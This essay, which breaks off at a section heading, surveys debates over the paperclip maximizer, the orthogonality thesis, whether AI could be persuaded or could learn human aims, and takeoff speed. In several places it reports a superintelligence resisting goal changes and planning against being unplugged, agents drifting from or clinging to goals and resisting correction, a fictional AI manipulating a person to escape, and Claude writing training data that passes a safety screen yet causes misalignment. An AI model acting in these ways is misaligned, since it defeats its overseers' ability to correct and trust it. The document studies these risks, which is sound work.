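# entirelyuseless's doubts about the paperclip maximizer and other AI-risk scenarios

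## The paperclip scenario and the commenter who doubted it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than any human. Its only final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does this so competently that it uses up the Earth as raw material. People who worry about advanced AI have used the example since the early 2000s to argue that a machine could destroy humanity without malice.

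Between about 2014 and 2018, entirelyuseless, a pseudonymous commenter and blogger, doubted that advanced AI would turn out this way. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

### Bostrom's scenario

Yudkowsky was the first to mention the paperclip machine, on a mailing list, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the version that critics usually quote. It takes up only a couple of sentences in a short paper, which Bostrom himself described as a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas. (Bostrom wasn't calling for a halt, either. The paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could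 help against other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.)

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, and thought it perfectly possible for such an intellect to want nothing except paperclips. A well-meaning team of programmers could produce one by making a big mistake in the design of its goal system. This assumes what Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, the same knowledge of chemistry would help one chemist make a malaria drug and another make a nerve agent, and it doesn't determine which of the two a chemist will want to make.

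Then the machine has to become powerful enough that nobody can stop it. Bostrom thought that getting from the computers of 2003 to roughly human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stretch might take "days rather than years". A machine at that level could design better hardware and improve its own source code, and copying it would cost almost nothing. A rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days, weeks or months is called a fast takeoff. For example, a program might do the work of one ordinary engineer in March and outperform every laboratory in the world by May. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander described the alternative, in which AI improves slowly and the world ends up with many machines of about equal ability, which people can adjust until they cooperate. A paperclip maximizer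 would have rivals in that world. The scenario may not need a fast takeoff, though. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, includes a variant in which society has already automated most things and the first borderline general AI takes over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

Bostrom's paperclip machine "would resist with all its might" if its makers tried to give it a better goal. The paper contains an argument for why, although Bostrom applied it to a friendly machine. If an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it will reject the change, because it judges the change, like every other option, by its effect on X. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article largely by Yudkowsky, gives a similar example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because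 he doesn't now want anybody killed.

Holding on to one's goal is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to win an election both need money, and both need to stay alive. A paperclip maximizer would likewise seek resources, knowledge and its own survival because they would help it make paperclips.

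Bostrom's argument about top goals has a condition that people tend to leave out when they retell the story. He wrote that humans have a jumble of competing drives and may not have a top goal at all, so the argument need not apply to them. It applies to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". He saw this as a reason to build machines that way, since a friendly one would stay friendly. The argument would not cover a machine whose motives were more like a person's, and much of the disagreement between sceptics and worriers is about whether advanced AI will have such motives.

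The last step is the conversion of the Earth, and after it "increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories. Here the scenario needs the machine to be a maximizer. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. A maximizer is an agent that works out, for each action $a$ open to it, the expected utility

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

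An expected utility maximizer scores each action by adding up the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by how probable the action makes it, and takes the action with the highest total. For the paperclip maximizer, $U$ is the number of paperclips, and human lives add nothing to it. Suppose one plan will certainly yield a million paperclips, and another has a 1% chance of yielding a billion and otherwise yields none. The second plan has an expected utility of ten million, so the machine chooses it. An office manager who wants paperclips buys a box and goes home, but the maximizer never finishes, because it always rates a world with one more paperclip as better.

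entirelyuseless emphasized that not every pattern of preferences fits a utility function. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function can represent those preferences, because it would have to give tea both a higher number than juice and a lower one. Only coherent preferences, which are free of such contradictions, correspond to a single utility function.

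### Possible, efficient or likely

A lot of the dispute arises because people on both sides appeal to the orthogonality thesis as though it were one claim. Arbital distinguishes a weak form from a strong form, and introduces both with a story in which an alien comes to Earth and credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble working out which policies lead to how many paperclips, and they would remember to harvest food in the meantime. If humans can work this out for pay, a mind could do so without pay, just because it wanted paperclips. The weak thesis is that such a mind exists somewhere in the space of possible designs.

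The strong thesis is that this mind needs no defect to work, so pursuing paperclips is no harder for it than the problem of making them. This could be false. If a machine could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot made it worse at thinking in general, then a paperclip maximizer would be possible but not very intelligent. Yudkowsky offered a numerical version in the Arbital thread *I am pretty surprised by ho...*, where orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal to it in technology.

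Even the strong thesis is about how well such a machine would think once it existed. How hard it would be to program that goal into a machine is a separate matter and, according to Arbital, depends on the design. One theoretical design, AIXI-tl, can only have goals about its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework so that its goal was to make diamonds in the outside world. Neither form of the thesis predicts what people will build, and the article says explicitly that orthogonality does not imply anything about whether a researcher would want to make a paperclip machine or a nice one.

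The thesis is useful as a reply to people who think a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to become good, however badly its makers built it. If the thesis holds, a badly built machine can stay bad however intelligent it is, which is worth knowing but is far from a forecast that this will happen.

Anton Geraschenko complained about this gap in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...* (2016). He called orthogonality "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it, and worried that they may not notice themselves switching. He tried the usual arguments on other claims of the same shape, such as that there are arbitrarily powerful agents with circular preferences, or agents whose goal is to maximize phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed in and that doesn't exist), and found it hard to keep his thinking steady. One of the arguments on Arbital can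 be applied to other claims in this way. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one of them to have any property you like. The article concedes that this would work equally well for any property of a mind, so the argument doesn't help much in predicting which properties to expect.

Showing that the scenario is likely, and not just possible, takes a further argument. Bostrom's was that the programmers would make a big mistake. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant something different from the start. In his version, the makers give the AI some other, sensible goal, and its internal processes settle on an aim that looks completely arbitrary to humans. This is why *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* is now named after squiggles, tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ever order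 a machine to produce. Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the target is small. In a passage that a reader quoted under Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016), he pictured an extremely wide space of smarter-than-human systems, in which the designs that people could align with their own aims make up a small, narrow region. A small target matters much less to someone who aims well, so Soares's case also depends on the claim that researchers are unlikely to hit it without a much better understanding of how their systems reason.

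Hardly anyone in this debate expects literal paperclips. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, collected the best-known disaster stories, found that they all seemed "kind of silly", and was fairly sure that Bostrom never meant his to be realistic. The wiki's editors agree that it wasn't meant that way, and say the example used paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a thing. Kaufman complained that critics can answer each story with an obvious "but why wouldn't you just..." and then stop listening.

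The remaining disagreement is about the general type of machine, a very capable one that pursues a single alien aim without restraint. Alexander also had doubts about this type. He pointed out on Slate Star Codex that the picture of AIs as strategic maximizers of programmed goals dates from the early 2000s, before the big advances in neural networks, and that a machine built from such networks might end up with a mishmash of desires more like a person's. He labelled the whole post uninformed speculation. His view is consistent with both forms of the orthogonality thesis.

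### entirelyuseless

Readers have to piece together the commenter's case from short comments, because entirelyuseless never developed the doubts about AI into a treatise. The name appears on LessWrong as entirelyuseless and entirelyuseless2, and there was also a blog, Entirely Useless. The entirelyuseless2 account has no posts, only comments on other people's posts, on subjects ranging from the value of living forever to whether everyone in a video was in on the trick. Several of these comments begin by granting that the post is basically right, then add a qualification or a reason that its author left out.

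Two opinions in the entirelyuseless2 comments bear on the paperclip scenario, though neither is about AI. One is that people do not have utility functions. They sometimes prefer A to B and sometimes B to A, with no coherent reason, and the most they can do is make their preferences less inconsistent. entirelyuseless applied this to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your money and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If there is no ceiling on how much utility an outcome can have, a large enough promised reward outweighs any doubt about the stranger's honesty, and a strict maximizer pays. entirelyuseless thought that paying was insane, and that people who make their preferences more consistent should stay close to normal, which here means accepting a ceiling.

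This seems to me right, or nearly so, as a description of people, but it doesn't settle what machines will be like. Engineers might build a machine with the tidy preferences that humans lack, as Bostrom recommended.

The other opinion is that good and evil are not arbitrary. entirelyuseless2 thought Yudkowsky was mistaken to judge them by human preference alone, and held that they have something to do with "what is and what can be". Someone can believe this and still accept the orthogonality thesis. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximizer has no rival theory of goodness, because it only calculates how many paperclips an action will produce. The thesis conflicts with a further belief, that anyone who understands what is good will be moved by it.

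On AI, entirelyuseless2 remarked that computers mostly sit and compute, and that making them more intelligent need not change this. Such comments and the LessWrong discussions around them raise three questions. Could someone persuade an intelligent machine to stop making paperclips? Would machines that learn nearly everything from people also pick up human aims? And does more intelligence turn a computer into a maximizer at all?

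## Could an intelligent machine be persuaded to stop making paperclips?

In 2015 a commenter on LessWrong argued that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't really be intelligent, because anything intelligent would stop once a reliable enough source told it that stopping was good. The comment was on Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which he posted on 24 June 2015, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary note from Vast, the company he runs. Archived copies leave out commenters' names, so the argument may not be entirelyuseless's own, but it depends on a view of good and evil that entirelyuseless held.

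### A speaker with a very good record

The commenter started from the point that an intelligent machine has to understand abstract concepts, since otherwise it couldn't even hold a conversation. It would therefore understand someone who told it that making no more paperclips would be "good for you (the AI)". Now suppose that this speaker has already made 100 billion statements to the machine, and that each of them proved on checking to be at least 99.999% likely to be true. The machine would almost certainly believe the new statement too, and so it would stop. The commenter thought that nothing incapable of this simple process would be "intelligent in any meaningful sense". (A person making one statement a second would need about 3,200 years to get through 100 billion, so the speaker would probably have to be another computer.)

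The commenter admitted that this argument isn't conclusive. The machine might understand the claim and answer that it's absurd, because nothing is good or meaningful for it except making paperclips. But the commenter didn't expect a real machine to answer that way, since abstract reasoners seem to treat claims about what is good the same way they treat other claims about the world.

The commenter concluded that the orthogonality thesis may well be true in principle, across all possible intelligent beings, but "false in practice", partly on the grounds that a goal like maximizing paperclips may be too complicated for anyone to program directly. The persuasion argument would still apply if somebody did program such a goal, because it is about a machine that is already making paperclips.

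### Whether the machine would believe the speaker

A reliability of 99.999% leaves room for one false statement in every 100,000, so as many as a million of the 100 billion could be false. Whether to believe any particular statement also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If a reliable friend says it's raining, you take an umbrella, but if the same friend says it's raining frogs, you look out of the window. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

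$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{speaker makes the claim}\mid\text{it is true})}{P(\text{speaker makes the claim}\mid\text{it is false})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine starts with odds of 1 to a billion that stopping would be good for it. Suppose also that the speaker is 100,000 times as likely to claim this if it's true as if it's false, which is roughly 99.999% reliability on a yes-or-no question. Multiplying the starting odds by 100,000 gives 1 to 10,000, so the machine still thinks the claim is almost certainly false. If it had started at 1 to 1,000, it would have ended at 100 to 1 in favour and believed the speaker.

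How sceptical the machine would be at first depends on what it takes "good for you" to mean. If it takes the phrase to mean "leads to more paperclips", the claim is close to a contradiction, and odds of one to a billion might be too high. The claim could still be true in odd cases, such as if the speaker knows that an army will destroy every paperclip in existence unless the factories close. The machine would then close them, but only to protect the paperclips it already had.

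The machine might also wonder about the speaker's motives. It could check all the earlier statements, and someone who wanted it to believe a single falsehood would have had good reason to build a record of true statements first, just as con artists often repay a few small loans promptly before asking for a large one.

I don't think these problems defeat the argument, because a better record could outweigh the same doubts. If the machine had checked all 100 billion statements and found no errors, it might reasonably put the error rate at about one in 100 billion. Starting odds of one to a billion would then become 100 to 1 in favour. The argument's step from believing to stopping is much harder to fix.

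### What "good" would have to mean

entirelyuseless2's remark that good and evil are "not arbitrary" comes from a comment about living forever. Besides rejecting Yudkowsky's view of good and evil, the comment accuses Yudkowsky of an excessive personal preference for life. That complaint assumes that a preference can be excessive by some standard other than preference. If Yudkowsky can want life too much, a machine can want paperclips too much, and a speaker who tells it so might be right.

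Without a standard of this kind, the speaker can only tell the machine that people would like it to stop. A paperclip maximizer could be certain of that and use the information to work out who was likely to unplug it.

The standard that entirelyuseless2 had in mind, what is and what can be, is vague. It could be read in Aristotle's way, where what is good for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is and what it can become. Deep roots, for example, are good for an oak tree whatever anybody prefers. "Good for you (the AI)" would then be a factual matter, as the 2015 argument requires, but making paperclips might in fact be good for the AI. A good knife is one that cuts well, and by the same reasoning a good paperclip machine could be one that makes a lot of paperclips. The claim would then be false, and a reliable speaker wouldn't make it.

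### Knowing without caring

The standard reply on LessWrong since 2013 has been that the AI knows but doesn't care. A machine can understand in detail what people call good, and even predict their moral judgments better than they can themselves, without wanting to act on it. One commenter there pointed out that, similarly, people understand the goal of maximizing paperclips perfectly well, and this doesn't make them want to pursue it.

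In the expected utility formula, a maximizer that learns something new revises the probabilities $P(o\mid a)$ but not $U$, which counts paperclips. So a true statement about goodness can change the machine's actions only if it changes how many paperclips the machine expects from each one. If it doesn't, the machine can accept the statement and keep making paperclips without being stubborn or confused.

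The commenter's evidence on the other side was how abstract reasoners behave. In 2015 the only ones anyone could observe were humans, who have other motives besides beliefs. Even humans don't reliably act on what they believe. Many smokers, for example, sincerely believe that quitting would be good for them but keep smoking.

A defender of the argument can point out that any working mind seems compelled to accept some truths, and that a machine able to work out calculus might also work out the moral facts, if there are any. But if a paperclip maximizer gets a multiplication wrong, it orders the wrong amount of wire and makes fewer paperclips. It loses no paperclips by ignoring the claim that it ought to stop, whereas acting on the claim would end its production. The pressure to get mathematics right therefore wouldn't force it to act on morality.

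Some people on LessWrong have argued that to understand suffering fully is to share it, so a machine that really understood suffering couldn't cause it for the sake of paperclips. Even if that is true, a machine without this kind of understanding could still outmanoeuvre people by predicting how they behave when they suffer. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer that was good at achieving its goals would be just as dangerous if everyone agreed that it wasn't intelligent. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis aimed mainly at philosophers, avoids the dispute over the word by treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, and suggests "efficiency" as a better term.

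The paper also includes an online commentator's joke about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. It argues mainly against what it calls convergence, the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Builders who wanted some other goal would try to keep their machine from changing it, for the same reason that Bostrom's machine would resist a better goal. Convergence requires these builders to fail nearly always, even when they expect the change. The 2015 argument has the same difficulty. Anyone who wanted a machine to keep making paperclips could design it to treat moral advice as information about the adviser, and it isn't obvious why this would make the machine worse at anything else.

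*General purpose intelligence* suggests it is more plausible that a machine couldn't have some particular goals, and "false in practice" could mean only that making paperclips is one of them. That would be much less reassuring, because a machine that couldn't have that goal might have another that was just as bad for people. The paper adds that if builders can't give machines the goals they intend, accidents might lead to a wider range of goals instead of the same goal in every machine.

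A reader of *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a later LessWrong post, objected to the suggestion that a clever agent would see that some things aren't worth doing. The reader asked, "Worth it relative to what?" If worth is always relative to a goal, nothing is worth more to the machine than paperclips, because making them is its goal.

To meet this objection, entirelyuseless would have to show both that "good" refers to something real and that believing an action is good motivates the believer to do it, whatever else they want. Philosophers have argued about the second point at least since David Hume, who held that reason alone can't move anyone to act. But a more modest claim would be enough for the practical conclusion: the machines people actually build will learn the word "good" from people and, along with it, some tendency to do what is called good. The expected utility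 formula doesn't rule this out, because such a machine might not maximize a fixed $U$.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a model trained on text chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. They aren't obviously maximizers, and researchers can test whether they keep to a goal while receiving messages that could draw them toward a different one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, gave each agent a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received distractions including news of competitors' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders who wanted more profit. None of the messages directly ordered it to change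 its goal.

The researchers measured drift by how much pressure reduced the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. They ran every test with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the messages favoured lower emissions. Agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the messages favoured profit. Pressure moved the models in both directions, so they weren't responding only to reasons for doing good. A supporter of the 2015 argument might still take the difference in scores as a sign that the models leaned towards the goal that many people would call better.

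The agents drifted much less when the prompt told them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other one. This wording reduced drift proportionally more in the two more capable models. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in the hardest setting. Such an instruction is about as close as a prompt comes to a paperclip goal, and the greater capability of these two models didn't prevent them from following it.

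Much of the drift may have come from the agents copying patterns in earlier text rather than from persuasion. In another version of the experiment, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch back to their main one. The longer they had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted afterwards, even when nobody sent them messages in its favour. Arike and colleagues also found evidence that agents become more prone to copying such patterns as the text gets longer.

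Obedience could also explain the drift that followed the emails. An agent that hears from its firm's unhappy stakeholders may conclude, as an employee might, that the firm now wants something else, and change its investments to match. Its real aim, if it has one, could be the same as before. To test the 2015 argument more directly, researchers could train a goal into a model and let it check thousands of statements from one source. The source would then tell the model that the goal was bad, and the researchers would record separately whether the model believed this and whether it changed what it did. A model that believed the source but kept pursuing the goal would know the goal was bad without caring.

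More recent agents are harder to pressure into abandoning their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund, and they mostly kept to it under pressure. But they often gave it up when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. They continued as the weaker agent had, although nobody had given them a better reason to abandon the goal. The paper also warns that agents which resist drift may resist correction by people, which would make them more dangerous if their goal was bad.

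## Would machines that learn from people take on human aims?

The commenter who imagined the trusted speaker in 2015 also doubted that anyone could program a goal like making paperclips. This doubt came from the essay under discussion, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, in which Cannell argued that people are born with hardly any of their mental abilities and learn the rest.

### Simple drives and a complicated goal

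Cannell defined a universal learning machine as one that starts with a prior that favours some models of the world over others, an initial utility function or reward system, and a general learning algorithm. The machine takes in a stream of observations, produces a stream of actions, and keeps rewriting its own internal program to get more reward. Before it learns anything, its storage would hold a small amount of learning code and mostly random noise.

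Cannell thought that the human brain works this way. The rival view, popularized by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is that the mind consists of many specialized programs that evolved for particular jobs, such as recognizing faces or choosing mates. Part of Cannell's evidence against it was a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rewired ferrets' brains so that signals from the eyes went to the region that normally handles sound. The region developed the features of visual cortex and could process vision, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, and they process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise serve vision. Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify much mental machinery in detail. One visual area of the human brain has about 200 million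 neurons, so the genes must build it by repeating a simple pattern.

A reader of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognize faces. Many newborn mammals also behave in complex ways before they have had time to learn much. Another critic pointed out that parrots do better than cats at language tasks, although cats have much larger brains. So the strong version of Cannell's claim is probably wrong, but the argument about paperclips needs only a weaker one, that minds build most of their motives from a few simple drives.

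The commenter concluded that people have an extremely simple value system and learn everything else, and that the most feasible AIs would be the same. One obstacle to adding "maximize paperclips" is that a programmer has to install the drive before the machine has learned anything, when it has no concept of a paperclip. Evolution could make babies like sugar because the tongue has sensors for it, but a camera has no sensor specifically for paperclips. The programmer would have to define a paperclip, including whether a bent wire too small to hold any paper counts. The commenter thought it would be even harder to program an AI directly to maximize human utility, so the argument also implies that writing a friendly goal by hand would be difficult.

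One could easily argue from here that AI made from human material would pick up human aims. If a machine has to learn nearly all of its goals, and people wrote nearly everything it learns from, it will mostly come across human goals. The commenter didn't make this argument, and entirelyuseless isn't known to have made it in any comment. If people have no utility functions, as entirelyuseless2 held, a machine couldn't copy one from them and would have to learn its aims from the untidy record of what they say and do.

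### Cannell's reply

Cannell agreed that nobody was likely to make a paperclip maximizer by accident, but thought it was possible to make one on purpose. A universal learning machine can have any utility function, but its makers would have to start it with a rough one and then train it in just the right way. Evolution produced humans, who more or less carry out the goal "be fruitful and multiply", and Cannell thought engineers could probably produce a machine whose goal was to "be fruitful and multiply paperclips". Evolution gave humans separate desires, such as for a mate and a lasting relationship, that usually led to children, without giving them the concept of reproductive success.

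Language models have strengthened Cannell's side of this exchange. A model trained on much of the internet already has the concept of a paperclip, so people can refer to paperclips in plain English, just as Arike and colleagues told their stock-trading agents to minimize carbon emissions. An instruction in a prompt isn't a final goal, since an agent may follow it only because it has learned to follow instructions. But developers could have one model estimate how many paperclips another model's actions would produce, and use the estimates as rewards in training. They might not get exactly the goal they wanted, but they would no longer have to define a paperclip by hand.

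Cannell was more worried about goals that are easy to specify, such as maximizing knowledge or one's own future freedom of action, and expected both to produce very dangerous agents. A machine designed only to maximize knowledge could learn a great deal about people, including how to charm them, and have no reason to care what happened to them. Cannell compared such a machine to a sociopath and thought the film *Ex Machina* illustrated the most likely kind of dangerous AI. In the film, a robot wins a young programmer's sympathy, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in the building.

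On this account, a machine that learns from people gains human knowledge, but it comes to care about humans only if its initial drives include something like altruism. Cannell knew of no realistic proposal for building that in. A partial success could also go wrong if, for example, the machine cared only about its creator and then behaved oddly when the creator died.

Someone in the thread replied that people's values also differ slightly from one another's. That is reassuring as long as nobody is much more powerful than everybody else. Someone also said that paranoia, supreme ambition and tribal loyalty are human values, and that a superintelligence would be safer without them.

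*Foom & Doom 2*, a much later LessWrong post, still raises the sociopath worry. It predicts that without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people, including its own programmers, live or die. The author expects this AI to be a different type from today's and thinks researchers who focus on language models are far too optimistic.

### Bringing up a machine

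On Slate Star Codex, Alexander was more hopeful that a machine could pick up morality from examples. A parent points at a sparrow and says "bird", then at a raven, and perhaps explains later that a bat isn't one. The child can soon recognize birds without being able to define them. Alexander thought children learn "good" and "bad" in a similar way, and that a machine good at forming categories might do the same. The usual objection is that the machine might learn that happiness is good and then inject everybody with heroin. Alexander answered that people don't reach this conclusion from their own upbringing, but admitted not knowing why.

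Yudkowsky replied that this was drawing the target around the arrow, since humans would call whatever moral conclusions their brains happened to reach common sense. He said a paperclip maximizer could be just as impressed that its own kind never make the human mistake of thinking a microscopic paperclip isn't a paperclip. Alexander answered that firing the same cannon from the same spot is a promising way to hit a target you have already drawn. A reader objected that an artificial neural network isn't the same cannon.

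Even small differences between learners may affect which aims they take on. In a 2015 LessWrong thread about the best criticisms of AI risk, someone arguing with Cannell noted that 2–5% of human children don't turn out well, although they have human brains and a human upbringing. The critic had sociopaths in mind, and thought that only a few genes separated them from other people. The genetics are probably more complicated, but the argument only requires the difference to be small compared with the difference between a person and an AI.

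Cannell replied that civilization has survived its sociopaths, and that builders needn't make machines like them. They could raise many designs in simulated worlds, keep the most altruistic, and move those to less restricted simulations and eventually to the real world. The machines would know only about as much as medieval people did and wouldn't realize they were in a simulation. Cannell thought even a million smart, evil minds would hardly be dangerous if they knew so little. The critic doubted that a superhuman mind would stay fooled, and expected somebody in a basement with a simpler design to finish first.

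The selection is also a problem, because the testers can choose machines only by whether they behave altruistically in the simulation. A machine that grew up in a simulated medieval village might share its bread because neighbours who get bread give some back. The testers wouldn't find out what it would do once it needed nothing from anyone.

Sotala, who has written about how machines could learn human values, discussed a related objection. Children learn to share partly because they are born with a tendency to return favours. A machine would probably lack this tendency, so it might form a different idea of sharing from the same lessons. Sotala suggested that the brain's rules for learning concepts may be simple enough to copy. There may also be one best way to organize a given kind of data for a given task, in which case different learners would tend to arrive at the same concepts. A machine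 could then come to understand what people mean by sharing, but it might still not care about sharing.

A machine that only imitated people might not need the right drives, as long as it did what a person would do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that imitation training has a safe target, because a perfect imitation would be indistinguishable from a human. They respond to six arguments, two of them Yudkowsky's, that a sufficiently advanced imitator could still cause human extinction. Their case seems strong for a pure imitator of ordinary people in ordinary situations. But a reader of *Just Imitate Humans?*, another LessWrong post, worried that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. An imitation that runs in thousands of copies and thinks much faster than the original is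 in unusual circumstances from the start.

The leading models aren't pure imitators, either. Their developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by humans, and then reward them for successful answers and actions. The second stage can reward a method that no person would use, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover that stage.

### Goals that nobody chose

It may not matter that a paperclip goal is too complicated to program if a machine can acquire such a goal without anybody programming it. Yudkowsky's squiggle maximizer gets its goal this way. Such accidental goals can arise when developers reward one thing and the machine learns to pursue something else that went along with it. In an example from Alexander's post, you say "bark", the dog barks, and you give it a treat. The dog still has to work out whether the treat was for barking on command, barking whenever you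 speak, or standing next to you. Some of Alexander's readers used evolution as another example. It favoured people who had children, but the people it produced mostly want sex, and many of them use contraception. Developers wouldn't need to define squiggles to end up with a machine that maximizes them, just as evolution didn't need to define contraception to produce people who use it.

Cannell's hypothesis makes accidental goals more plausible, because it attributes so much of a mind to training. It also suggests that these goals are likely to be things that accompanied reward during training. A dog won't conclude that its treats are for collecting stamps, because no stamps were around when it got them. If a machine is trained mostly on human conversation and human work, the things that accompany reward will be things like pleasing people, finishing tasks and seeming honest. Machines that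 wanted only these could still do a great deal of harm, but their aims would at first be fairly recognizable. The aims might become less recognizable if a capable machine found new ways to satisfy them, much as artificial sweeteners satisfy a taste that evolved for fruit. Making squiggles could be one of those ways, although nothing in the argument makes that likely.

Experiments on Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, give some idea of what machines learn from human-style text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude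 should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

The result about advice is encouraging for Alexander's view. After training on helping other people with their dilemmas, the model behaved better in its own, whereas a sociopath might give excellent advice and ignore it. But the dilemmas were fictional, and the direct training shows that a model can improve on a test without behaving better elsewhere. People also decided what the model should learn and chose its lessons to match, so the experiments don't show that a machine would learn good conduct from whatever people happen to have written.

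Similar material can also teach bad conduct. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude was allowed to practise against the screen and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. Because the attack was deliberate, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary stories have the same effect by accident. But it does make a careful upbringing harder to arrange, because a story that teaches the wrong lesson can pass a screen.

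### How long an education takes

If a mind has to learn almost everything, it may need a long education, which would seem to rule out a fast takeoff. Entirelyuseless took no position on takeoff speed in any known comment. Cannell associated the expectation of a fast takeoff with the beliefs that the brain is a complicated mess of special circuits and that it is far from efficient. He rejected both beliefs, and calculated that the brain is already near the practical limits of energy efficiency for what it does. A machine with similar abilities would then need a similar amount of energy for each thought, at least in the near future, although its owners could buy more energy.

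Readers of Slate Star Codex also argued about how long a machine's education would take. One said it takes years to teach a child basic morals. Alexander replied that it also takes years to teach a child the board game Go, and that AIs can learn faster. The reader answered that a computer can easily automate its Go lessons, but lessons by praise and scolding may have to run at the speed of the human teachers. Another reader added that AIs don't learn more from each game than people do but play vastly more games, which works only where a computer can simulate the activity and keep score.

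The first reader also thought the order in which a machine learns things matters. Even a fast learner could be dangerous if it becomes able to do serious damage before it learns that it shouldn't. Human toddlers also have to learn not to do damage, but they are small enough for adults to restrain while they learn.

A long education may not cause much delay after the first machine has finished it, because a company can copy a trained model at little cost, while every child has to start from the beginning. If it takes two years to train one machine as a competent engineer, there could be 10,000 copies of it the following week.

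The economist Caplan (2016) rejected rapid gains in capability for less theoretical reasons. Yudkowsky had asked which step in the case for worrying about AI he denied, and Caplan picked this one, adding that he would be grateful for self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years. (Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by 2025.) Yudkowsky replied in the comments that how long AI takes to arrive is little guide to how fast it will improve afterwards. He also made a testable prediction, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass for human in an hour-long conversation testing any human ability and life as we know it was still going on two years later.

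Recent measurements show AI progressing much faster than Caplan expected, but not leaping ahead within days. METR (November 2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

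Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, the time needed to go from 27 hours to a full working year, about 2,000 hours, would be

$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{2000}{27}\approx 22\text{ months}$$

So machines that have to learn can still develop much faster than a human child. The tasks are mostly software tasks, which suit this kind of learning because a computer can often check the answer. Progress may be slower where it can't. The doubling time could also get shorter if AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, as a fast takeoff would require.

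## Does more intelligence turn a computer into a maximizer?

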